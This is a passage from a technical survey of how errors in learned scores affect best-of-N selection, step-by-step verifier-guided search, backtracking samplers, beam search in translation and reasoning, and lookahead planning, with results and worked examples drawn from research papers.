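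Gui and colleagues prove a version that holds. Suppose the answers are ranked from lowest to highest score. As N grows, the average true quality of the chosen answer cannot switch between rising and falling more often than average true quality does along this ranking. If quality has a single peak along the ranking, the best-of-N curve also has at most one peak. One more candidate matters only if it beats the N already drawn, so its effect depends mainly on how quality changes around the top 1/N of the ranking. Raising N therefore moves the choice up the ranking, which can smooth out a dip in quality but cannot create a new one.

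### What decides between the regimes

Khalaf and colleagues use how true quality changes at the two ends of the ranking to work out whether more candidates will help or hurt. More candidates eventually help if true quality is still rising at the top of the ranking, and eventually hurt if it is falling there. For questions with right and wrong answers, Yano and colleagues give a similar classification, with a more direct test for what happens when there are still few candidates.

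| Usual course of accuracy | Does a right answer usually outscore a wrong one? | Which answers get the most extreme scores? |
|---|---|---|
| Steady improvement | Yes | Right ones |
| Rise, then fall | Yes | Wrong ones |
| Fall, then rise | No | Right ones |
| Steady decline | No | Wrong ones |

The test for the start follows from the case of two candidates. The score affects correctness only when exactly one of them is right, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p). If the right one then wins with probability q, accuracy becomes p² + 2p(1 − p)q, a gain over a single answer of

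p(1 − p)(2q − 1).

Adding a second candidate raises accuracy whenever the score correctly ranks more than half of the pairs that contain one right and one wrong answer (q > 1/2). For example, if the base policy is right 30% of the time and q is 70%, a second candidate raises accuracy to 38.4%.

With many candidates, the choice depends on a much smaller part of the ranking. At N = 64, nearly half of the chosen answers come from the top 1% of scores. A reward model could rank most pairs correctly and still be wrong about these top-scoring answers, as in the trap example. However, pair accuracy was still a useful warning sign in Gui and colleagues' measurements.

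Even when accuracy never falls as candidates are added, it can rise slowly. Suppose the base policy is right 10% of the time, and the scores of right and wrong answers are normally distributed with the same spread, with the mean for right answers one standard deviation higher. The score then ranks the right answer above the wrong one in 76% of pairs, and accuracy keeps rising with more candidates. A batch of 50 contains at least one right answer 99.5% of the time, but best-of-50 returns a right answer only 45% of the time. With 1,000 candidates, it does so 71% of the time. Yano and colleagues prove that improvement is generally this slow when scores are normally distributed. With a perfect selector, the error rate falls exponentially with the number of candidates, but with an imperfect one it falls roughly like a power of that number, or more slowly still. How often a large batch contains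 a right answer is therefore a poor guide to how often a learned score will pick one.

### Measured curves

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) reports the clearest recent falls. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters wrote up to 512 answers to each question, and OASST chose among them. The questions came from GSM8K; MATH-500, which contains harder mathematics problems; and BigBench-Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks from outside mathematics.

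| Questions | Accuracy at its peak | Accuracy with 512 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% |

OASST sometimes ranked wrong answers high and correct answers low. In one problem, Sarah does 400 pounds of laundry, four times as much as David, and Raymond does half as much as Sarah. The correct answer, the difference between Raymond's and David's loads, is 100 pounds. The answer that OASST ranked first out of 1,000 gave its reasoning in numbered steps but mistakenly made Raymond's load half of David's and got 50. For another problem, OASST ranked a short, correct answer 976th.

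Formatting probably explains part of the measured fall. The instructions asked for the final number in a prescribed form, and Yu and colleagues found that high-scoring answers often ignored this. A user who only wanted the right number would then lose less than the table shows. But the laundry answer was wrong in substance, and so were other high-scoring answers the researchers examined.

Khalaf and colleagues ran a larger experiment in which they varied the score's training. A language model had written 12,600 answers to each of 800 instructions. A reward model trained on human preferences supplied the "true" quality, and the researchers trained much smaller reward models to imitate its preferences, using between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons. In half of the conditions, they corrupted a quarter of the comparisons at random.

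A rise in quality followed by a fall was more common, and sharper, when the comparisons were corrupted or few. In some runs, quality fell from the first additional candidate. In others, it stayed flat or fell over small and medium batches, then rose again. The experiment produced at least three of the four regimes using reward models that shared an architecture and a source of preferences. True quality was also a learned score, so any fault shared by the large and small reward models would not show up as a loss of quality.

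Gui and colleagues found much less harm. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters wrote 256 answers to each problem in GSM8K and MATH-500, and four reward models chose among them. When the reward models saw both the question and the answer, none of the eight curves had a statistically clear fall. When a reward model saw only the answers, there was still no clear fall on GSM8K, and the only one on MATH-500 was the six-point drop.

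Accuracy on GSM8K fell with OASST and a 3-billion-parameter base policy, but not with Gui and colleagues' four reward models and a larger policy, so the benchmark alone doesn't determine the outcome. The range tested could also explain part of the difference, since Gui and colleagues stopped at 256 candidates and Yu and colleagues at 512.

Harm appeared earliest in programming. All the harmful cases in Gui and colleagues' broader set of 65 combinations involved programming, and in some of these the harm began with the second candidate. So a developer who uses best-of-N for code has more reason to check a small N than one who uses it for school mathematics.

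### Do stronger reward models remove the turning point?

Huang and colleagues' comparison is the best direct evidence because all four reward models scored answers from the same base policies. On GSM8K, the weakest reward model made results worse with 8,192 candidates, and the two largest gave the biggest gains. But the reward models also differed in training data and methods, so size may not explain the results.

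Newer reward models don't necessarily do better. Yu and colleagues also tested two small ones from the 2025 Skywork-Reward-V2 series, with 0.6 and 1 billion parameters. On GSM8K, accuracy rose and then fell with both, and neither did as well as the older OASST.

In theory, better scores should often move the turning point a long way without removing it. In Yano and colleagues' model with normally distributed scores, wrong answers catch up with right ones at about seven candidates if the means are one point apart and the standard deviation is half a point larger for wrong answers. If a better reward model doubles the gap between the means, they catch up only at about 3,000. At 64 candidates, that improvement would turn a harmful score into a useful one. But wrong answers' scores still have the wider spread, so wrong answers eventually overtake right ones. To remove the turning point, the reward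 model would have to make the spread of right answers' scores at least as wide as that of wrong answers' scores.

Gui and colleagues found the same distinction in simulations. When errors had heavy tails, a stronger correlation between score and true value delayed and reduced the fall in quality but did not prevent it. With the mildest heavy tails they tried, quality kept rising up to 512 candidates, although theory guarantees that it eventually falls.

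Huang and colleagues' worst-case bound behaves similarly. The loss from the score's errors grows as √N · ε, so halving the error allows four times as many candidates for the same worst-case loss. For any error above zero, the bound keeps growing with N until it reaches the full scale.

For small batches, it may not matter whether a fix removes the turning point or only moves it to a larger N. If the answers a reward model picks start getting worse only at 100,000 candidates, a service that draws 16 avoids that problem. The difference matters more when a developer keeps increasing N because earlier increases improved the answers.

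The questions also matter. With the same reward model and base policy, Yu and colleagues found that performance fell from its peak by about eight percentage points on GSM8K but almost 16 on BigBench-Hard, where hardly any of the selected answers were correct. The turning point depends on the combination of score, base policy and task, so a reward model that shows none on school mathematics may still have one on less familiar problems. The base policies in the two experiments with OASST had only about 3 to 7 billion parameters, and the largest reward model had 8 billion. Much larger systems may do better on these tasks, but developers will also use them on harder ones.

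## Scoring unfinished answers at every step

Best-of-N works only if at least one of the N complete answers is good, and long answers that are good throughout can be rare. If a 50-step solution goes wrong at step 3, the language model still writes the other 47 steps before the system scores the result and rejects it. A process verifier scores unfinished answers, so the system can abandon a bad start early and use its computation on better ones. But the system then acts on the score at every step instead of once at the end, so small errors in the score can affect the answer at many points.

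### What a perfect score would make possible

*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) analyses this exchange. In the simplest version of the problem, each answer is either right or wrong, and the goal is to sample only right answers, in the same relative proportions as the base policy produces them.

The base policy writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The ideal score for a prefix, meaning the text so far, is the probability V that the base policy will end up with a right answer if it continues from there. The system then picks each next token a with a probability proportional to

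π(a | prefix) · V(prefix + a),

where π(a | prefix) is the base policy's own probability of writing a next. By Bayes' rule, this gives the probability of a on the condition that the finished answer will be right. Picking every token this way therefore produces only right answers, in exactly the intended proportions.

Scoring unfinished answers can save a great deal of computation. Suppose the base policy writes a, b or c with equal probability at every position, and an answer is right if it contains no c. A complete answer of 20 tokens is right about once in 3,300 tries, and one of 100 tokens about once in 4 × 10^17 tries. With a perfect score for unfinished answers, the system scores three options at each position, so it writes a right answer of 100 tokens after scoring 300 options. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no method that scores only complete answers can avoid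 exponential growth in the number of tries as answers get longer.

Nobody has the perfect score in practice, so developers usually let the base policy finish many partial answers, record which ones end up right, and train a network to predict the outcome from the prefix. Others train a network to judge whether the latest step is correct, which is a different question from whether the final answer will be right. Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* that a step can be correct and get a high step score while only restating the problem, which brings the solution no closer.

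### How small errors build up

Suppose the score in the three-token example is perfect except that it overrates every prefix ending in *a* by 10%. Tokens *a* and *b* are equally good, so each should appear half the time. The system instead picks *a* with probability 1.1/2.1, or 0.524.

Over 400 tokens, it writes "a" about 210 times on average instead of 200. The standard deviation is 10, so the average excess is about one standard deviation, which is hard to notice in a single answer. Over 10,000 tokens, it writes "a" about 5,238 times instead of 5,000. The standard deviation is now 50, so the excess is nearly five standard deviations, and hardly any answer looks like a draw from the intended distribution. Measured in standard deviations, the bias grows with the square root of the length.

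The effect on individual answers is much larger. An answer of 400 "a"s becomes about 120 million times too probable, although its score is only 10% too high. The score of the whole prefix contains the 10% bonus for "a" only once, but the system compares only the possible next tokens at each step, so it applies the bonus again every time.

Every one of these answers is still right, because the score correctly gives zero to any prefix containing c. But their mix is no longer the intended one. That matters to someone who wants varied examples, such as test cases for a program, but not to someone who needs only one right answer.

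In a second example from Rohatgi and colleagues, the answers do lose quality. The base policy writes 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the value of an answer is its share of 1s. The target distribution gives each position a 73% chance of being a 1. The learned score is the true value of the prefix without its last token, so it arrives one step late. It is never off by more than a factor of about 1.9, but it gives the two possible next tokens the same score. The system therefore picks between them at random, and its answers contain 50% 1s, the same as with no score. One step later, the score does reveal whether the last token was a good choice, but the system can no longer change it.

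Neither problem arises if the score is *consistent*, meaning every prefix's score equals the average score of its one-token extensions, weighted by the base policy's probabilities. The score that overrates *a* is inconsistent because it scores a prefix ending in *b* correctly but scores that prefix's extensions 5% higher on average. A consistent score can still be wrong, but it is then exactly right for a slightly different goal. If a consistent score is always within 10% of the truth, the system gives every complete answer a probability within a factor of 1.21 (1.1 squared) of the intended one, however long the answer is.

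Developers can get a consistent score by training a second language model, dividing its probability for each token by the base policy's, and multiplying the resulting ratios. Rohatgi and colleagues suggest that this consistency explains why such implicit scores have seemed to guide token choices better than explicit ones, though they may be harder to learn. A network fitted directly to outcomes won't necessarily give consistent scores.

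### Erasing tokens as well as adding them

Rohatgi and colleagues' remedy for inconsistent scores is an algorithm called VGB, which can erase the last token as well as add a new one. At a given prefix, it gives each possible next token the same weight as before, π(a | prefix) · V̂(prefix + a), where V̂ is the learned score. It gives erasing the last token the weight V̂(prefix). It then makes one of these moves at random, in proportion to the weights. (In the version they analyse, it also stays where it is half the time, for technical reasons.)

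In the example with the late score, this makes the late information useful. VGB erases a 0 it has just written with probability 0.65, and a 1 with probability 0.41. It therefore tends to erase bad tokens sooner than good ones, although the score didn't differ between them when the system chose them.

The prefixes form a tree, with the empty text at the root and complete answers at the leaves, and VGB takes a random walk on it. Each link can be given a weight equal to the base policy's probability of writing the longer prefix from the start, multiplied by that prefix's learned score. VGB's rule then amounts to choosing among the links at the current prefix with probability proportional to their weights. In the long run, this walk spends time at each prefix in proportion to the total weight of the links that meet there.

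A complete answer has only one link, so the long-run share of time VGB spends there depends on the base policy and the score of the complete answer, not on the scores of unfinished answers. Where a program can check complete answers exactly, as with many coding tasks, VGB approaches the intended distribution even if its scores for unfinished answers are off by a constant factor, though these errors make it take longer.

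If the prefix scores are within a factor of 1 + ε of their true values, the walk needs roughly H²·(1 + ε)^4 moves for answers of H tokens, ignoring constants and logarithms. The walk may stop at an incomplete answer, so the system may have to restart it up to about H times, though a known refinement brings the total back to about H². For 100 tokens, H² is 10,000, compared with 100 moves for adding tokens without ever erasing and 4 × 10^17 tries for judging whole answers in the three-token example.

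If the score for complete answers is also learned, its errors affect VGB's output, but they don't multiply as answers get longer. A 10% error in that score again changes the probability of any complete answer by at most a factor of 1.21.

These guarantees require the score to be accurate as a ratio, so a small absolute error isn't enough. Suppose only one of the 2^100 possible strings of 100 zeros and ones is right, and the score returns zero for every prefix of up to 50 tokens. The largest error is 2^−50, less than a millionth of a billionth. But the score gives no guidance over the first 50 tokens, so finding the right start takes on the order of 2^50 tries.

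Rohatgi and colleagues also prove that a small mean squared error, measured on the logarithm of the score, isn't enough. In some problems that meet this condition, no method that relies on the learned score can reach most of the good answers with reasonable probability. A bound on mean squared error was enough for Huang and colleagues' guarantees for choosing among complete answers. It isn't enough here because early choices can lead to prefixes that the base policy rarely produces, where the score can be badly wrong without affecting the average. If the ratio between score and truth is moderate on average over the *intended* answers, VGB still reaches most of them with reasonable probability, but the proof then requires on the order of H^5 moves.

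### Backtracking in small experiments

The most detailed test used strings of correctly nested brackets. Rohatgi and colleagues trained a small language model on strings in which 80% of the brackets were square, then had it complete an unfamiliar string that began with only round ones. It did so correctly 2.8% of the time. The researchers fitted a score to 10,000 of the model's completions and compared ways of using that score, drawing 3,000 completions with each.

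| Method | Average steps per completion | Correct | Different correct completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 17 | 2.8% | 43 |
| Sampling by score, never erasing | 17 | 58.0% | 132 |
| VGB | 393 | 93.2% | 137 |
| VGB with momentum | 78 | 96.4% | 120 |
| Best of 2 tokens at each position | 34 | 38.1% | 109 |
| Best of 8 tokens at each position | 136 | 97.5% | 18 |
| Best of 32 tokens at each position | 544 | 92.6% | 1 |

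Momentum makes the walk less likely to reverse direction. It cut the number of steps by about four-fifths, but in a further test on 12 prompts, VGB with momentum matched the intended mix of completions no better than sampling without erasing. Plain VGB matched the mix better on all 12 prompts.

The last three rows show that choosing the highest-scoring of several tokens at each position raised accuracy up to eight candidates, but 32 candidates gave lower accuracy than eight. The drop is too large to be chance, although it comes from one prompt and one trained score. With 32 candidates, the system almost always found the highest-scoring token, so it wrote practically the same completion every time, and all its correct completions were identical. Choosing the best of eight was more accurate than VGB and took about a third of the steps, so it is the better choice for getting a single correct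 completion, unless variety also matters.

In another test, the language model had to write a sentence of 32 tokens without the letter e. Unaided, it managed this six times in 10,000 attempts. The usual method bans every token containing an e. This is a very crude score because it checks what the model has written but not where the sentence is heading. One result mentioned "two hamburgars" because the model had already started the word "hamburgers" and could only continue by misspelling it. VGB could backtrack from such dead ends, and a larger language model acting as judge usually found its sentences more coherent.

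These experiments used short outputs and pretrained models with at most half a billion parameters, so they are better evidence that the mechanism works than that it is useful in practice. *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (2026) extends the theory by showing that VGB is a special case of a broader family of random walks that can return to earlier states. *Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets* (2026) adapts the idea to models that produce continuous data by gradually removing noise. With an error-prone verifier, the distance from the target distribution fell from 2.78 after 512 rounds to 1.07 after 32,768, close to the 1.00 achieved with an exact verifier. Several competing methods kept producing a distorted mix of outputs when the verifier's errors were large.

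### Keeping only the best partial answers

Many systems that solve problems step by step use *beam search* instead of random sampling. Beam search keeps a fixed number (the beam width) of partial answers. At each step, it extends each one in several ways, scores all the extensions, and permanently discards all but the highest-scoring ones.

Beam search can fail even with a perfect value function, because that function scores an unfinished answer by its average outcome, not the best outcome it can reach. In an example from Rohatgi and colleagues, applied here to answers of 20 binary tokens, an answer that starts with 1 is always worth about 0.002. An answer that starts with 0 is worth 1 if its last ten tokens are all 0, and nothing otherwise. A base policy that writes tokens at random meets that condition about once in 1,000 tries, so an opening 0 has an average value of only 0.001. Beam search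 therefore prefers an opening 1, and with a width of up to 512 it discards every prefix that starts with 0, so its final answer is worth 0.002. Sampling in proportion to the same perfect score starts with 0 a third of the time and, when it does, always finds an answer worth 1. Beam search does better in other examples, so neither method is best for every problem.

### Exact search in machine translation

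Beam search was the standard method in machine translation long before developers applied it to reasoning. In translation, the learned score is the probability the model assigns to a sentence. Practitioners had noticed that very wide beams made translations shorter and worse, but nobody knew which translation had the highest score, because there are too many possible sentences to score them all.

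In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) found a way to compute a translation model's top-scoring translation. Each additional word multiplies a sentence's probability by a number below 1, so a partial translation can only lose probability as it grows. Once its probability falls below that of some complete translation, an exact search can safely discard it. They used this method to find the top-scoring translation for each of 2,169 English sentences, and no search can optimise the score further than that.

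| Search method | Translation quality (BLEU) | Sentences where it missed the top-scoring translation | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the most probable word each time | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, width 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half of the sentences, the translation model gave its highest score to an empty translation. Beam search produced good translations because it usually failed to find the highest-scoring one. Even when it kept 100 partial translations at each step, it missed the highest-scoring translation 54% of the time.

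If a model gives each word of a good 20-word translation a probability of 0.7, the whole translation has a probability of 0.08%, so an empty translation wins if the model gives just 0.1% to stopping immediately. That error would be tiny by ordinary measures of accuracy, and it would not affect a search that skips the empty translation. A smaller error is enough for longer sentences, and for sentences of more than about 40 tokens the top-scoring translation was almost always empty. A larger and better model from the same group still gave the empty translation the highest score for 25.8% of sentences.

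The damage came mainly from a bias towards short translations. Stahlberg and Byrne ran a slower version of the search that forced translations to be the same length as the human ones, which was possible for about half of the sentences. On those sentences, exact search scored 37.9 BLEU, against 37.0 for ordinary beam search. Dividing each score by the sentence's length, a common correction, raised exact search from 27.2 to 36.4, still slightly below uncorrected beam search. Once length was controlled, maximising the score did little harm. But banning very short translations didn't solve the problem, because the search then returned translations only slightly longer than the minimum.

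The problem was also less widespread than these figures suggest. In *Empirical Analysis of Beam Search Curse and Search Errors with Model Errors*, He, Sun and colleagues (2023) examined sentences individually and found that fewer than 30% had either worse translations with wider beams or search errors. Both problems were milder in more accurate models but persisted even in one that was 95% accurate. For most sentences, the model already gave the beam search translation a higher probability than the human one. He and colleagues conclude that searching harder for probable translations is not a promising way to improve translation quality.

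### Beam search with a learned verifier

In translation, the model that proposed the words also supplied the score. In mathematical reasoning, developers usually train a separate verifier, which might be expected to hold up better. Yu, Li and Wang (2025) tested this in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, using two 7-billion-parameter language models, Mistral and DeepSeekMath, on the GSM8K school problems and the harder MATH problems. As verifiers, they trained a value model, which predicts whether a partial solution will end up right, and a process reward model, which judges whether each step is correct.

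They compared beam search with plain sampling, in which the language model writes complete solutions independently, with no verifier guiding it. At each step, beam search considered eight candidates for every solution it kept. They measured *solution coverage*, the share of problems for which at least one finished solution was right.

With a single finished solution, beam search was well ahead of plain sampling, by more than 20 percentage points for both language models on GSM8K with the process reward model. But plain sampling caught up as the number of solutions grew. On GSM8K with the process reward model, it had overtaken beam search by 16 solutions and led by about five points at 32. On MATH with the value model, it overtook beam search at four solutions and led by about 20 points at 32.

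The table shows beam search's lead, in percentage points, over plain sampling on MATH with DeepSeekMath. For the "unfamiliar" rows, neither the language model nor the verifier had trained on problems of that difficulty.

| Problems | Value model, 1 solution | Value model, 32 solutions | Process reward model, 1 solution | Process reward model, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
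| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 4, unfamiliar | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 5, unfamiliar | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

With 32 solutions, beam search fell further behind on unfamiliar problems. The gap widened clearly with the value model but only slightly with the process reward model. With one solution, however, the process reward model had a slightly larger lead on unfamiliar level 5 problems. Its generally weaker results may reflect its training data, which Yu, Li and Wang describe as noisy and partly unlabelled.

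Plain sampling does better on solution coverage because its independent solutions differ more from each other. If each solution has a 10% chance of being right, 32 independent ones include at least one right solution 97% of the time. The solutions that survive a beam search often share their first steps. If all 32 share an opening that is sound 80% of the time, coverage can't exceed 80%, however good the later steps are. Coverage suits tasks with a reliable final check, such as formal proofs or programs with good tests, where one right solution among 32 is enough. Someone without such a check still has to pick one of the 32, with all the difficulties of best-of-N. Beam search's large lead with a single solution may matter more to them.

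Comparing methods by the number of finished solutions also favors beam search, which tries about eight versions of each step and so writes several times as much text per finished solution as plain sampling does. If both methods used the same amount of computation, beam search's lead with one solution would be smaller and its deficit with 32 would be larger.

To find out why beam search failed, Yu, Li and Wang traced the unsolved problems step by step. They had the language model finish each partial solution 4 times on GSM8K or 16 times on MATH, and called it viable if any attempt reached the right answer. In 77% to 89% of the failures with the value model, the value model had at some step ranked the viable partial solutions too low to survive. In the rest, the language model had produced no viable candidate. Selection errors were therefore far more common than generation errors, although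 the viability labels are imperfect. A partial solution with a 5% chance of success would pass the 16-attempt test only 56% of the time, and a wrong line of reasoning can reach the right number by luck.

Such errors add up much as they do in the three-token example. If each selection keeps at least one viable partial solution 97% of the time, ten selections in a row do so only 74% of the time. Adding candidates didn't reliably make a single selection safer either. When Yu, Li and Wang increased the number of candidates at the first step to as many as 256, more problems had a viable candidate, but the verifier's success at keeping one rose only slightly, levelled off or fell. Most of the damage occurred when viable candidates were rare, which is when search would be most useful.

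### Where step-by-step search has helped

In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) measured the accuracy of the final answer, which is closer to what most users want. They ran beam search with three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 5,975 questions from ten subjects, including medicine, logic and mathematics. At each step, they selected from k² candidates, where k is the beam width. They compared a process reward model with a score that takes less compute, the language model's own confidence in its text.

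| Language model | Accuracy without search | Width 4, process reward model | Change at width 4, own confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 42.3% | 51.2% | −3.9 points |
| Llama | 59.2% | 65.4% | −5.4 points |
| Qwen | 71.7% | 75.1% | about 0 |

The same search with the same language model therefore helped or hurt depending on the score. Both this process reward model and Yu, Li and Wang's were trained on the Math-Shepherd data, so the quality of the verifier is probably not the main reason the two experiments had different results. Dalal and colleagues never gave the verifier more than 16 candidates at a step. The losses that Yu, Li and Wang found at 32 solutions came from searches with 256 candidates at a step, and their searches with few candidates also did well. Dalal and colleagues did not test wider beams because a single run on one subject at width 4 already took about a week on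 one graphics processor.

They also propose a formula for the largest useful number of candidates. If one candidate is right, its true quality exceeds that of the others by Δ, and the score has normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, the limit is

n̂ = 1 + exp(Δ² / (2σ²)).

With Δ equal to σ, this gives between two and three candidates, and with Δ equal to 2.33σ it gives 16. With about this many candidates, the highest-scoring wrong one can be expected to score as high as the right one. Dalal and colleagues say that search over more candidates than this should be expected to do harm, but that doesn't follow from their assumptions. With Δ equal to σ and 16 candidates, choosing the highest-scoring candidate gives the right one about 26% of the time, roughly four times as often as a random draw (6%). As with best-of-N, search would do harm only if wrong steps scored higher on average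 than right ones or had more variable scores. One of these probably explains the losses when the models' own confidence was used as the score.

Other researchers have tried to keep the benefit of early guidance while discarding less on the basis of the verifier's scores. Yu, Li and Wang replaced strict ranking with a random draw that favoured high scores. This increased how often the value model's selections kept a viable partial solution, by 2 to 6 percentage points on familiar problems and 5 to 12 on unfamiliar ones. Fadeeva and colleagues developed this idea into a complete method. The language model proposes a next step, and the system accepts it with a probability equal to the product of two scores, one for the step's correctness and one for the chance of eventual success. After five rejections, the system draws one of the rejected steps at random, favouring higher scores. It builds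 several solutions independently in this way and returns the most common final answer.

Fadeeva and colleagues tested the method on five sets of questions, using language models of 1.5 to 4 billion parameters. They report higher average accuracy than voting alone, votes weighted by a verifier, or beam search. About 46% of steps needed the random draw that follows five rejections, so the accepted steps only approximate the distribution that the two scores define. Because each solution is built separately, one misjudged step spoils only one vote, whereas in a beam search it can remove every viable solution at once.

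## Planning ahead with a learned value or world model

A planner chooses among actions by predicting what would follow from each. It needs a model of the world, which predicts the next state after an action, and a value function, which scores the last state it predicts. A chess program has the exact rules built in and learns only the value function, but a robot usually has to learn both. A planner typically takes the first action of the plan with the best predicted result, then plans again from the state it reaches.

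### What a small error can cost

Planners usually multiply a reward that arrives t steps ahead by γ^t, where the *discount factor* γ is a number below 1, so later rewards count for less. Let V*(s) be the highest total that any policy can expect from state s, and suppose the learned value function is within ε of V* in every state. The simplest planner is greedy. It picks the action with the highest immediate reward plus γ times the learned value of the next state. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, slightly tightened an earlier result by Dimitri Bertsekas and proved that a greedy planner falls short of the best policy by at most

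2γε/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01 the limit is 1.98, or 198 times the error.

To prove this, take the state where the greedy planner loses most, and call that loss L. The planner picks an action b over the best action a only if b looks at least as good. The learned values can make b look at most γε better than it is and a at most γε worse, so b's true value is at most 2γε below a's. The planner then continues from the next state, where it loses at most L, discounted by γ. So L ≤ 2γε + γL, which rearranges to the bound.

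A small example can come arbitrarily close to the limit. An agent in a car park can leave for free, or stay and pay a fee of just under 0.0198 at each step. Being inside and being outside both have a true value of zero, because the agent can always leave for free. But the value function assigns 0.01 to "inside" and −0.01 to "outside". The agent therefore estimates the value of leaving at −0.0099 and the value of staying at very slightly more, so it stays at every step. Its total discounted loss is almost 1.98.

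Whether a loss of 1.98 is large depends on how much reward is available. If the agent can earn up to 1 at every step, the largest possible total is 100, and the loss is about 2% of it. If the only reward is a single 1 at the end, the bound exceeds the largest possible total and guarantees nothing. Singh and Yee point out that a policy can also fail completely while its loss stays small. With γ = 0.99, a goal worth 1 that lies 500 steps away has a discounted value of only 0.007, so a policy that never reaches it loses only that much.

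The bound depends on the largest error in any state, ε, which can't be found by testing only typical states. Singh and Yee show how to limit ε without knowing V*. If δ is the largest change when each state's value is recalculated by looking one step ahead, then ε is at most δ/(1 − γ). But a δ of 0.01 only limits the loss to 198, which is more than the whole scale of 100. The bound also counts harmless errors, such as a constant added to every value.

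### Looking further ahead

A planner that looks h steps ahead adds up the predicted rewards for those steps and uses the value function only for the state at the end. *How to Combine Tree-Search Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains that this is the same as looking one step ahead with the original value function after h − 1 rounds of exact recalculation. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so if the model of the world is exact, the limit on the loss becomes 2γ^h·ε/(1 − γ).

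| Steps of lookahead | Limit on the loss (γ = 0.99, ε = 0.01) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.98 |
| 10 | 1.81 |
| 100 | 0.73 |
| 500 | 0.01 |

Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2020), in *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning*, state a bound that shrinks faster, with 1 − γ^h in place of 1 − γ. The bound is right for a planner that carries out all h steps before replanning, but theirs replans after every step, and then the bound can fail. Suppose a planner looks two steps ahead, and the errors in its value function always make "pay a fee now, then take the free exit" look like the best plan. After paying, it replans, and the errors again favour a plan that starts with a fee, so it never reaches the free part of any plan. With the same γ and ε, it can lose almost 1.96, about twice their bound.

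With a learned model, looking further ahead means relying on longer predictions. *Online Planning with Lookahead Policies* (2019) includes a standard bound on their error. If a model's probabilities for the next state are off by at most ε in total, its probabilities for the state n steps ahead are off by at most nε. These errors add up across the rewards at each step, so the error in a plan's predicted total reward can grow with the square of its length. For a plan of h steps with rewards between 0 and 1, it is at most ε·h(h − 1)/2. With ε = 0.01, this limit is 0.45 out of a possible 10 for a 10-step plan, but 49.5 out of a possible 100 for a 100-step plan.

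Sikchi and colleagues combine both kinds of error. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and values between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), their limit on the error in a plan's predicted total simplifies to

γ^h · ε_v + (1 − γ^h) · γε_m/(1 − γ)².

Here ε_v is the largest error in the value function, and ε_m is the largest error the model makes in the probability of any event one step ahead. The expression is a weighted average, and looking further ahead moves weight from the value function's error to the model's. Each additional step therefore improves the guarantee if the model's term is smaller than the value function's, and weakens it if the model's term is larger. With γ = 0.99, the model's term is 9,900 times ε_m, so a model that is off by one part in 10,000 at each step counts about as much as a value function that is off by 1 on a scale of 100.

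This worst case assumes that the model's errors never cancel. Sikchi and colleagues expect the value function to be the weaker component when data are scarce. In their simulated robot tasks, lookahead made learning considerably more efficient.

The limits apply to any plan, but a planner picks the plan with the best predicted total, so the optimizer's curse applies as well. With ten possible actions at each step, there are ten billion ten-step plans. If the errors in their predicted totals were independent and normally distributed, the largest would be more than six standard deviations above zero. Plans that share steps also share errors, so the actual inflation in the chosen plan's total is smaller. Longer lookahead still puts more optimisation pressure on the model, even with the same number of actions per step and the same search method.

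Planning can also move an agent away from the data used to train its value function. Developers often train the value function to evaluate one policy and then let a planner choose the actions, so the agent may reach states that policy would never have visited. Sikchi and colleagues address this by keeping the planner's action sequences close to the policy's. *TD-M(PC)²* (2025) constrains the policy instead.

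Regularly re-estimating the value function doesn't necessarily give a better guarantee. *TD-M(PC)²* restates a classical bound for alternating between estimating the current policy's value and improving the policy. The long-run loss is at most 2γε/(1 − γ)², where ε is the error in each estimate. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, this is 198, a hundred times the bound for a fixed value function within 0.01 of V*. However, ε here measures error in the current policy's value rather than distance from V*, and it is usually easier to estimate the value of a policy one can observe than that of the best possible policy.

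### Games in which deeper search decides worse

Looking further ahead can make a program's decisions worse, even in a two-player game with exact rules. Programs for such games usually use *minimax* search, which looks a fixed number of moves ahead, scores the positions there, and works backwards on the assumption that each player picks the move that looks best for them. Around 1980, Donald Beal, Dana Nau and Judea Pearl each analysed artificial games in which deeper search led to worse decisions, an effect now called *lookahead pathology*. Their results contradicted what Nau (1983) describes as an almost universal agreement that deeper search improves decisions, which chess and draughts programs had seemed to confirm.

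In the simplest of these games, each final position is a win or a loss, independently of the others. A position is won for the player to move if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent. Suppose every position has two moves and 61.8% of the positions at the edge of the search are won for the player to move, which makes the share the same at every level. Suppose also that the evaluation function misjudges a random 10% of the positions at the edge.

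- In a lost position, both moves lead to positions that are won for the opponent. The search misjudges it if it misjudges either of them, which happens 19% of the time.
- In a position with one winning move, the search goes wrong if it misjudges that move and judges the other one correctly, which happens 9% of the time.
- In a position with two winning moves, it goes wrong only if it misjudges both, which happens 1% of the time.

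Averaged over all positions, the error rate rises from 10% to 11.7% after one level of search. The middle column of the table continues this calculation. The last column assumes instead that both moves in any position lead to the same result and that there are equal numbers of won and lost positions.

| Levels of search | Misjudged, independent positions | Misjudged, both moves always equal |
|---|---|---|
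| 0 | 10% | 10% |
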